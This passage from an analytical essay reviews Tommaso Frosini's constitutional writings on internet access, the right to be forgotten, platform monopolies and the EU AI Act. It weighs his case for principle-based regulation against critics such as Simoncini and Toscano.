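The other contributors to the 2011 collection also prefer to interpret the existing text, although they do not all rely on the same article. Alessandra Valastro bases the right on Articles 1, 2 and 3, because people use the internet for health care, work and education as well as speech. She fears that an amendment to Article 21 would weaken the link with equality. Passaglia starts from Articles 2 and 3. Maria Romana Allegri (2016), in *Riflessioni e ipotesi sulla costituzionalizzazione del diritto di accesso a internet*, accepts that the Constitution should change, but would put the addition among its fundamental principles and write "cyberspace" instead of "internet".

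Some of the disagreement was about what people were asking for. In *Internet e Costituzione* (2011), Gaetano Azzariti observed that calls for a "constitution for the internet" covered several different and sometimes confused ideas.

Frosini's argument about Rodotà's wording is the stronger one, but it is less clear that interpretation is enough without an amendment. Valastro concedes that an amendment would make the right less dependent on hesitant legislators and on the market. Interpretation works only if a court is willing to adopt it, and Italy's Constitutional Court had passed up two chances to do so, in 2004 and 2005. Tanzarella (2021) nevertheless cited Frosini's essay a decade later among the works that treat access as a social right.

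### The right to be forgotten

The right to be forgotten is a person's right to have outdated information about them erased, delisted or put in context. Delisting means a search engine stops showing a page when someone searches for the person's name. Frosini wrote about this right in 2012 and 2018, and summarised his position in the 2023 article.

Old news used to disappear into archives, but a search engine can bring it up at any moment. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people could ask a search engine to remove links to old news about them. Frosini welcomed the right and looked for a constitutional basis for it.

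Frosini bases the right to be forgotten on human dignity. People change, so an old news report that keeps circulating as though it were current gives a false picture of who someone is now. He holds that protecting personal identity requires protecting dignity, which he considers the foundation of all rights connected with the development of the person. Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law declares dignity inviolable, and he treats it as a principle common to liberal democracies. The right to be forgotten is also an exercise of computer freedom, since it lets people control their own data.

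Frosini explains well why outdated information can injure someone even if it was once accurate. His argument is less helpful when the public has a good reason to know the information. He calls dignity non-negotiable, but Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which codified the right in 2016, allows refusals that protect freedom of expression and information. If dignity always prevailed, a politician could have an old conviction removed from search results just before an election. Frosini's suggestion that publishers can sometimes add context avoids much of this difficulty, because readers keep the original report and learn what happened later.

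Frosini is less persuasive on how far the right to be forgotten should reach. In 2019 the Court of Justice decided that Google had to delist results on its European versions but not worldwide. Frosini calls this a step backwards. But worldwide delisting would let European authorities decide what people elsewhere could find, and in his 2014 editorial he warns at length about states that remove results from search engines.

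### The internet as a legal order

In *Internet come ordinamento giuridico* (2014), Frosini presents the internet as a legal order of its own, in which users regulate themselves and the state supports them. Italian jurists have long used the term "legal order" for organised groups other than the state. One example is sport, which has its own rules, judges and penalties, and which Frosini had written about in 2009.

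Some evidence supports the idea. Early internet users developed "netiquette", a code of good behaviour, without legislation. Passaglia discusses this code and considers it difficult but possible to count internet users as one of the "social formations" that Article 2 of the Constitution protects.

However, the internet is less independent of states than the theory might suggest. Omar Caramaschi, in *Tra deterritorializzazione del potere e mondializzazione giuridica*, reports the view that the network still depends on exchange points and cables in particular countries. Users also do not control all of its central institutions. ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses, is a private non-profit registered in California. In 2011, Frosini worried about ICANN's power to affect people's rights unilaterally, and he wanted the internet to have a stronger status in international law. He also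 wrote that year that freedom always needs an institutional framework, so he never thought self-regulation could do without public institutions.

Frosini criticised a Milan court's 2010 conviction of Google executives over a video that a user had uploaded. The video, posted to Google's video service in September 2006, showed schoolmates abusing a disabled boy. It stayed online for about two months and drew more than 5,000 views before Google removed it, after a report from the police. The court convicted the executives of unlawfully processing the boy's data. Frosini agreed that the video had violated the boy's privacy but thought the company should not be held responsible for it. He compared the ruling to punishing the managers of a car rental firm for their customers' traffic offences. Higher courts later acquitted the executives.

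The comparison works at upload, when Google could hardly have known what was in the video. It works less well after a complaint, because a rental firm cannot stop a customer from speeding but a platform can take down a video.

Manetti, one of the critics of 2006, returned to the wider subject in *L'ordinamento giuridico fondato dalle piattaforme* (2023). She describes how the idea of absolute freedom online triumphed in the internet's first years and then undeniably declined. Frosini's essays of 2011 and 2014 belong to the more hopeful period, though he never claimed that this freedom was absolute. In them he worries much more about government censorship than about the power of large companies.

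### The books

*Liberté Egalité Internet* brings these essays together. The 2015 edition has 192 pages and covers access, privacy, the right to be forgotten and older freedoms that the internet has changed, including association, private enterprise and voting. The third edition (2023) also includes a 2017 essay on the internet and democracy. In a warm review, Raffiotta writes that Frosini recognises the harm people can suffer online but thinks the internet's benefits for rights outweigh it. According to Raffiotta, Frosini also sees freedom of access as a way to tell liberal democracies from authoritarian states.

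Frosini also edited *Diritti e libertà in internet* (2017) with Oreste Pollicino, Ernesto Apa and Marco Bassini. Pasquale Costanzo wrote the opening chapter, on how technology has affected fundamental rights, and Frosini wrote the chapter on internet access.

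## Digital platforms and artificial intelligence, 2020–2026

Frosini had earlier been concerned with government censorship. From 2020 he paid more attention to the companies that run the internet's main services, and from 2022 to artificial intelligence. He reuses long passages from one work to the next, so his changes of mind show up mostly in small revisions.

The series begins with *Il Costituzionalismo nella Società tecnologica* (2020), an essay on constitutionalism in a technological society. That year Frosini also edited *Dati e algoritmi* ("Data and algorithms") with Sebastiano Faro and Ginevra Peruginelli and contributed a chapter on the right to personal data. *Apocalittici o integrati*, on constitutional aspects of digital society, followed in 2021. Its title recalls a 1964 book in which Umberto Eco divided commentators on mass culture into those who dreaded it and those who felt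 at home in it, and Frosini clearly belongs to the second group.

Frosini's main essay on AI is *L'orizzonte giuridico dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2022). He repeated much of it in *L'ordine giuridico del digitale* (2023), adding pages on disinformation and the power of platforms. The 2023 article is his latest full statement on AI found so far.

### Old rights and new technology

In the 2020 essay, Frosini still held that interpreters can draw new rights from the existing constitution. In 2022, he named this method "technologically oriented interpretation".

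Frosini applies this method to voter profiling. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to sort voters into categories. Frosini cites psychologists who found that 68 "likes" were enough to identify a user's skin colour with 95 per cent accuracy, sexual orientation with 88 per cent and political leaning with 85 per cent. He concludes that profiling damages the constitutional right to vote. Article 48 of the Italian Constitution, written with paper ballots in mind, makes the vote free and secret. But if the purpose of secrecy is to stop powerful people from learning and exploiting a citizen's political choice, a company that can infer that choice threatens the same interest. On that reading, Article 48 covers profiling without amendment.

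In 2020 Frosini wrote that the vote "is no longer secret", but in 2023 he wrote that it might no longer be secret, free and personal. The later version is better, because a good guess about someone's politics still does not reveal how they voted. Freedom is a stronger ground for concern than secrecy, because profiling lets a campaign tailor its pressure to each voter without anyone else seeing it. Even then, the method only identifies the right at stake, not what a judge should order Facebook to do.

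Frosini met a similar limit with digital inheritance, because no constitutional article provides a specific solution. Heirs may want a dead relative's emails, photographs and accounts, but the company that holds them may not accept a death certificate as sufficient. He found hardly any rules on this, even in the United States, and suggested that people leave written instructions with someone they trust.

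Frosini is critical of grand declarations of internet rights. Brazil's 2014 internet law requires interpreters to consider the nature of the internet and its "particular uses and customs", which he says will puzzle them. He doubts that the Italian Chamber's 14-point declaration has any legal force, and he finds the sociologist Anthony Giddens's proposal for a digital Magna Carta too ambitious. If parliament must pass a law, he would like it to guarantee everyone free wi-fi.

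### The case against detailed rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. A few uses are illegal, "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants carry many obligations, and most others carry few or none.

Frosini first objects that technology moves too fast for detailed rules, so a provision written today will hardly work as well tomorrow. He gave the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook was then promoting, as an example of what was coming next. The next big change was instead the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for the general-purpose models behind them, so legislators had to add a chapter. This supports his objection, although he did not foresee the change any better than the Commission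 did.

He prefers legislation that states principles and relies on promotional rules, which encourage an activity instead of threatening penalties. Its first aim should be to avoid holding back research, above all in medicine, where AI was already helping with diagnosis and treatment. He links this to Bruno Leoni's distrust of legislation. He also wants the law to adapt easily and to be "stable but not still", a phrase he borrows from the American jurist Roscoe Pound.

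Frosini treats Canada as a model of adaptability because its 2019 directive on automated decisions provided for a review every six months. The comparison is of limited use because the directive governs federal departments, while the AI Act also binds private companies, which would struggle to comply with rules that changed twice a year.

Frosini also discusses regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test an innovation for a limited time under an authority's supervision, with some ordinary rules suspended. The draft Act provided for them, but he did not think they could replace regular review. He is right, because a sandbox mainly tests the product rather than the rule that a review would examine.

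Frosini also objected that the draft gave governments too much discretion. He understood it to ban only "in principle" the use of "social scoring", in which public authorities rate people's trustworthiness based on their behaviour. It also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims of crime or prevent specific threats. Frosini feared that such discretion could become arbitrary power.

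This is a serious worry for a liberal, but it is in tension with his preference for principles, because principles are usually vaguer than detailed rules and leave more to whoever applies them. Frosini answers that the draft's exceptions are discretionary rules, not principles. Yet the usual way to limit police discretion is to specify in detail when officers may act and who must authorise them.

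He then describes support for AI as a renewed form of liberalism, and demands for pervasive regulation as a new statism through which states hope to establish sovereignty over the digital world. Some supporters of regulation do want such sovereignty, but the statist label does not fit others, who want to limit the power of companies or of the state itself.

### From the draft to the adopted Act

Frosini complained that even a lawyer used to reading legislation would have trouble finding a way through the "thicket" of the draft. The adopted text is much longer:

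| | Draft of 2021 | Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals (introductory explanations) | 89 | 180 |
| Articles | 85 | 113 |
| Annexes | 9 | 13 |
| Definitions | 44 | 68 |

He singles out an article with 44 paragraphs, which he gives as Article 4. These are the definitions, and they are in Article 3.

A law's length is only a rough guide to how much it burdens people, because some of the additions narrow it. The adopted Act does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, which fits Frosini's first priority. It also requires every member state to provide for at least one sandbox. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies as well as public authorities. The exceptions for facial recognition remain, but police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

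The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the remaining rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies longer to meet the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

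Italy added its own statute, Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. It sets out general principles for the research, development and use of AI, with the stated aim of promoting its "correct, transparent and responsible" use, and leaves much of the detail to government decrees. In form, this is closer to what Frosini had asked for, although the law also makes harmful deepfakes a crime. But it can be short partly because it takes its definitions from the AI Act and relies on that act for most of the duties placed on companies.

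### The unconstitutional algorithm

The constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini makes the opposing case in a 2020 essay on the "unconstitutional algorithm", which Frosini summarises in both of his articles on AI. An algorithm learns from data about the world as it is, including its injustices, and then helps to decide how people will be treated. If an employer has mostly hired men, for example, a program trained on its records may recommend men. Simoncini compares this to the error David Hume identified of deriving what ought to be from what is. The discrimination is part of the algorithm's structure, so correcting one decision will not remove it.

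He therefore proposes a doctrine of constitutional precaution, modelled on environmental law. Uncertainty about a technology's harmful effects would not justify leaving it unregulated. The law would have to protect constitutional rights before anyone puts an application into use.

In *Oltre il risk-based approach, verso un "costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale" nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Toscano (2025) argues that the AI Act's risk-based approach turns fundamental rights from limits on power into burdens to weigh against innovation. His best evidence is the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which treat manipulation by AI as illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Authorities judge this case by case from the harm's scale, intensity and duration. Some manipulation therefore remains lawful, although Toscano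 thinks it offends human dignity regardless of the harm it causes.

He also thinks the Act neglects harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage and the erosion of democracy. He wants designers to build dignity and equality into systems from the start, and argues for recognising a fundamental right to human interaction. This right would go beyond the Act's requirement that a person supervise the system.

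Toscano's example is good, but a ban on all manipulation would be hard to distinguish from a ban on persuasive advertising. A threshold of harm is one way to separate the two. He also makes the Act sound more reactive than it is, since providers of high-risk systems have to assess risks, check their data and keep technical documentation before they sell a system.

Toscano and Frosini are closer in method than their conclusions suggest. Toscano proposes extending existing constitutional guarantees to technology and, like Frosini, does not want to invent new law from nothing. They disagree about when those guarantees should operate. Toscano thinks protection becomes fragmentary when it is left to judges after the event.

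### Whether courts can come afterwards

Frosini first agrees with Simoncini ("all true, all right"), then objects that Italian scholars see the problem from the viewpoint of a "domestic jurist". AI is already in use in many countries with strong constitutions, and he expects their established guarantees to act as antibodies against any violation. The metaphor does little to answer Simoncini, who wants to prevent violations, because the body makes most antibodies only after an infection.

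Frosini also relies on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. He calls it a brake on the algorithm and mentions its exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. He omits the third exception, for decisions authorised by EU or national law, which matters most when a public authority makes the decision. An organisation may also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the program recommends.

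Elsewhere in the 2022 essay, Frosini agrees with scholars who consider the GDPR inadequate for AI. The regulation depends on consent to specific uses of data, while AI systems often reuse large quantities of data for new purposes. It also does not cover anonymous data. He adds that the large companies have mastered its complexity while small European firms struggle with the paperwork. These criticisms are reasonable, but they weaken the support that the GDPR gives his reply to Simoncini.

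He suggests, as a provocation, that AI could enforce privacy law. An algorithm would detect health, sexual or political data being processed without consent, then block the processing or lead to a penalty. Such a system would have to inspect the data it was protecting, and its automatic penalties could violate Article 22.

His strongest evidence is a group of 2019 Council of State rulings on software that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools, sometimes far from home. The Council held that an algorithm is a rule made by people, so judges must be able to examine it and check every part of the automated process. Under these rulings, public bodies cannot avoid judicial review by automating a decision.

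The same rulings show the limits of review after the fact. The ministry made the first of the disputed assignments in 2015, so teachers lived with the results for years before the Council ruled. They at least knew where the ministry had sent them and could suspect a mistake, whereas a job applicant filtered out by a program may never learn that one was used. Court review works if the person knows about the decision, can find out how the system reached it and can still obtain a useful remedy. When those conditions fail, existing guarantees do not satisfy the demand for protection in advance.

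Some advance rules would make later review more effective without going as far as Simoncini does. Frosini mentions, without objection, a 2016 French law on the digital republic that requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them and, on request, to explain how. Simoncini's principle is harder to apply because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't establish how much restriction a merely possible harm would justify. Restriction can also cause deaths, for example by keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals.

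### The power of the platforms

In 2023 Frosini makes his largest concession to supporters of regulation. He writes that Google has 88 per cent of search advertising, Facebook and its related services have 77 per cent of mobile social media traffic, and Amazon has 74 per cent of the e-book market. He gives no source or date for these figures, but concludes that all three companies are monopolies in the classic economic sense. He also cites the EU General Court's 2021 judgment against Google, which recognised the company's "superdominant" position.

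He thinks this concerns more than competition law, because a company that controls much of the market for information can also influence the market for ideas and steer politics towards its own interests. He quotes the American judge Louis Brandeis, who thought large centres of private power were dangerous to a free people. He proposes letting more companies compete, so that people can choose among more sources of information.

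Frosini complains that the European authorities have so far made themselves heard only "feebly", but he also counts the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 among the regulations that risk producing legal disorder. That law imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance, partly because ordinary competition cases were slow. The Commission began investigating Google's shopping service in 2010 and did not fine the company until 2017. If Frosini wants new firms to enter these markets soon, he needs either rules of this kind or a faster version of the older procedure, and he does not propose a way to speed it up.

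He also became more cautious about false information. In 2020 he said that fake news had always existed and trusted competition between sources to expose it. In 2023 he repeated this but distinguished fake news from disinformation, a broader corruption of public debate that spreads quickly online and threatens freedom of information. He still saw a "liberal flavour" in the American rule that largely frees platforms from liability for what users post.

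### Optimism about online democracy

Frosini thinks fears of a "dictatorship of the web" are exaggerated, as earlier fears about television were. He follows his father, who described a "new mass democracy" in which individuals use information networks to take part in public life, unlike the passive crowds of twentieth-century dictatorships. Representatives would have to go online and face the people they represent. He calls this the "horizontalisation" of politics.

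He expects electronic voting to replace the paper ballot, speed up results and reduce fraud, and he recommends online voting for party primaries. He suggests that people might vote from home with a television remote control, which could raise turnout, but he accepts that this would need safeguards to protect the freedom of the vote.

This is the least convincing part of his work on technology. Ordinary citizens can watch paper ballots being counted, but few can check a voting program. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election for this reason, and one might have expected a comparative lawyer to discuss the case. Voting from home also allows a relative or employer to stand over the voter. Frosini says in the same essays that platforms can profile voters and influence their opinions, but he does not consider what this would mean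 for a democracy that had moved online.

### A self-described dissenter

Frosini's *L'ordine giuridico del digitale* takes its title from *L'ordine giuridico del mercato* (1998), in which the jurist Natalino Irti argued that laws give the market its order and that politics ultimately determines those laws. Frosini argues that a dense body of legislation is the wrong way to order digital life, and returns to his earlier idea of the internet as a legal order of its own.

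Sterpa, de Vivo and Capasso adapted Irti's title in the same year for *L'ordine giuridico dell'algoritmo* (2023). Alessandro Sterpa, who later taught alongside Frosini at the School of Liberalism, explains in a note that he and Frosini reached the comparison independently. He believes that algorithms, whether or not they operate online, have the power to create order, and that this power can conflict with legitimate political authority. Sterpa and his colleagues therefore want stronger political control and some decisions reserved for humans alone.

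Clearer evidence of influence appears in *Inteligencia artificial, derechos fundamentales y democracia* (2025), where D'Aloia cites the 2020 essay for the idea of a social right in the digital sphere. This idea requires more of the state than any other part of Frosini's work.

At the end of the 2023 article, Frosini admits that his approach may seem illusory and too optimistic. He says his views may oblige him to sit with the dissenters, but "all the other seats are taken". He could fairly be called a dissenter among Italian constitutional lawyers. Patroni Griffi (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, still discusses the AI Act under the heading of "applied constitutionalism". Frosini's position had become less unusual in Brussels by the end of 2025, when the Commission was trying to simplify and delay parts of the Act.
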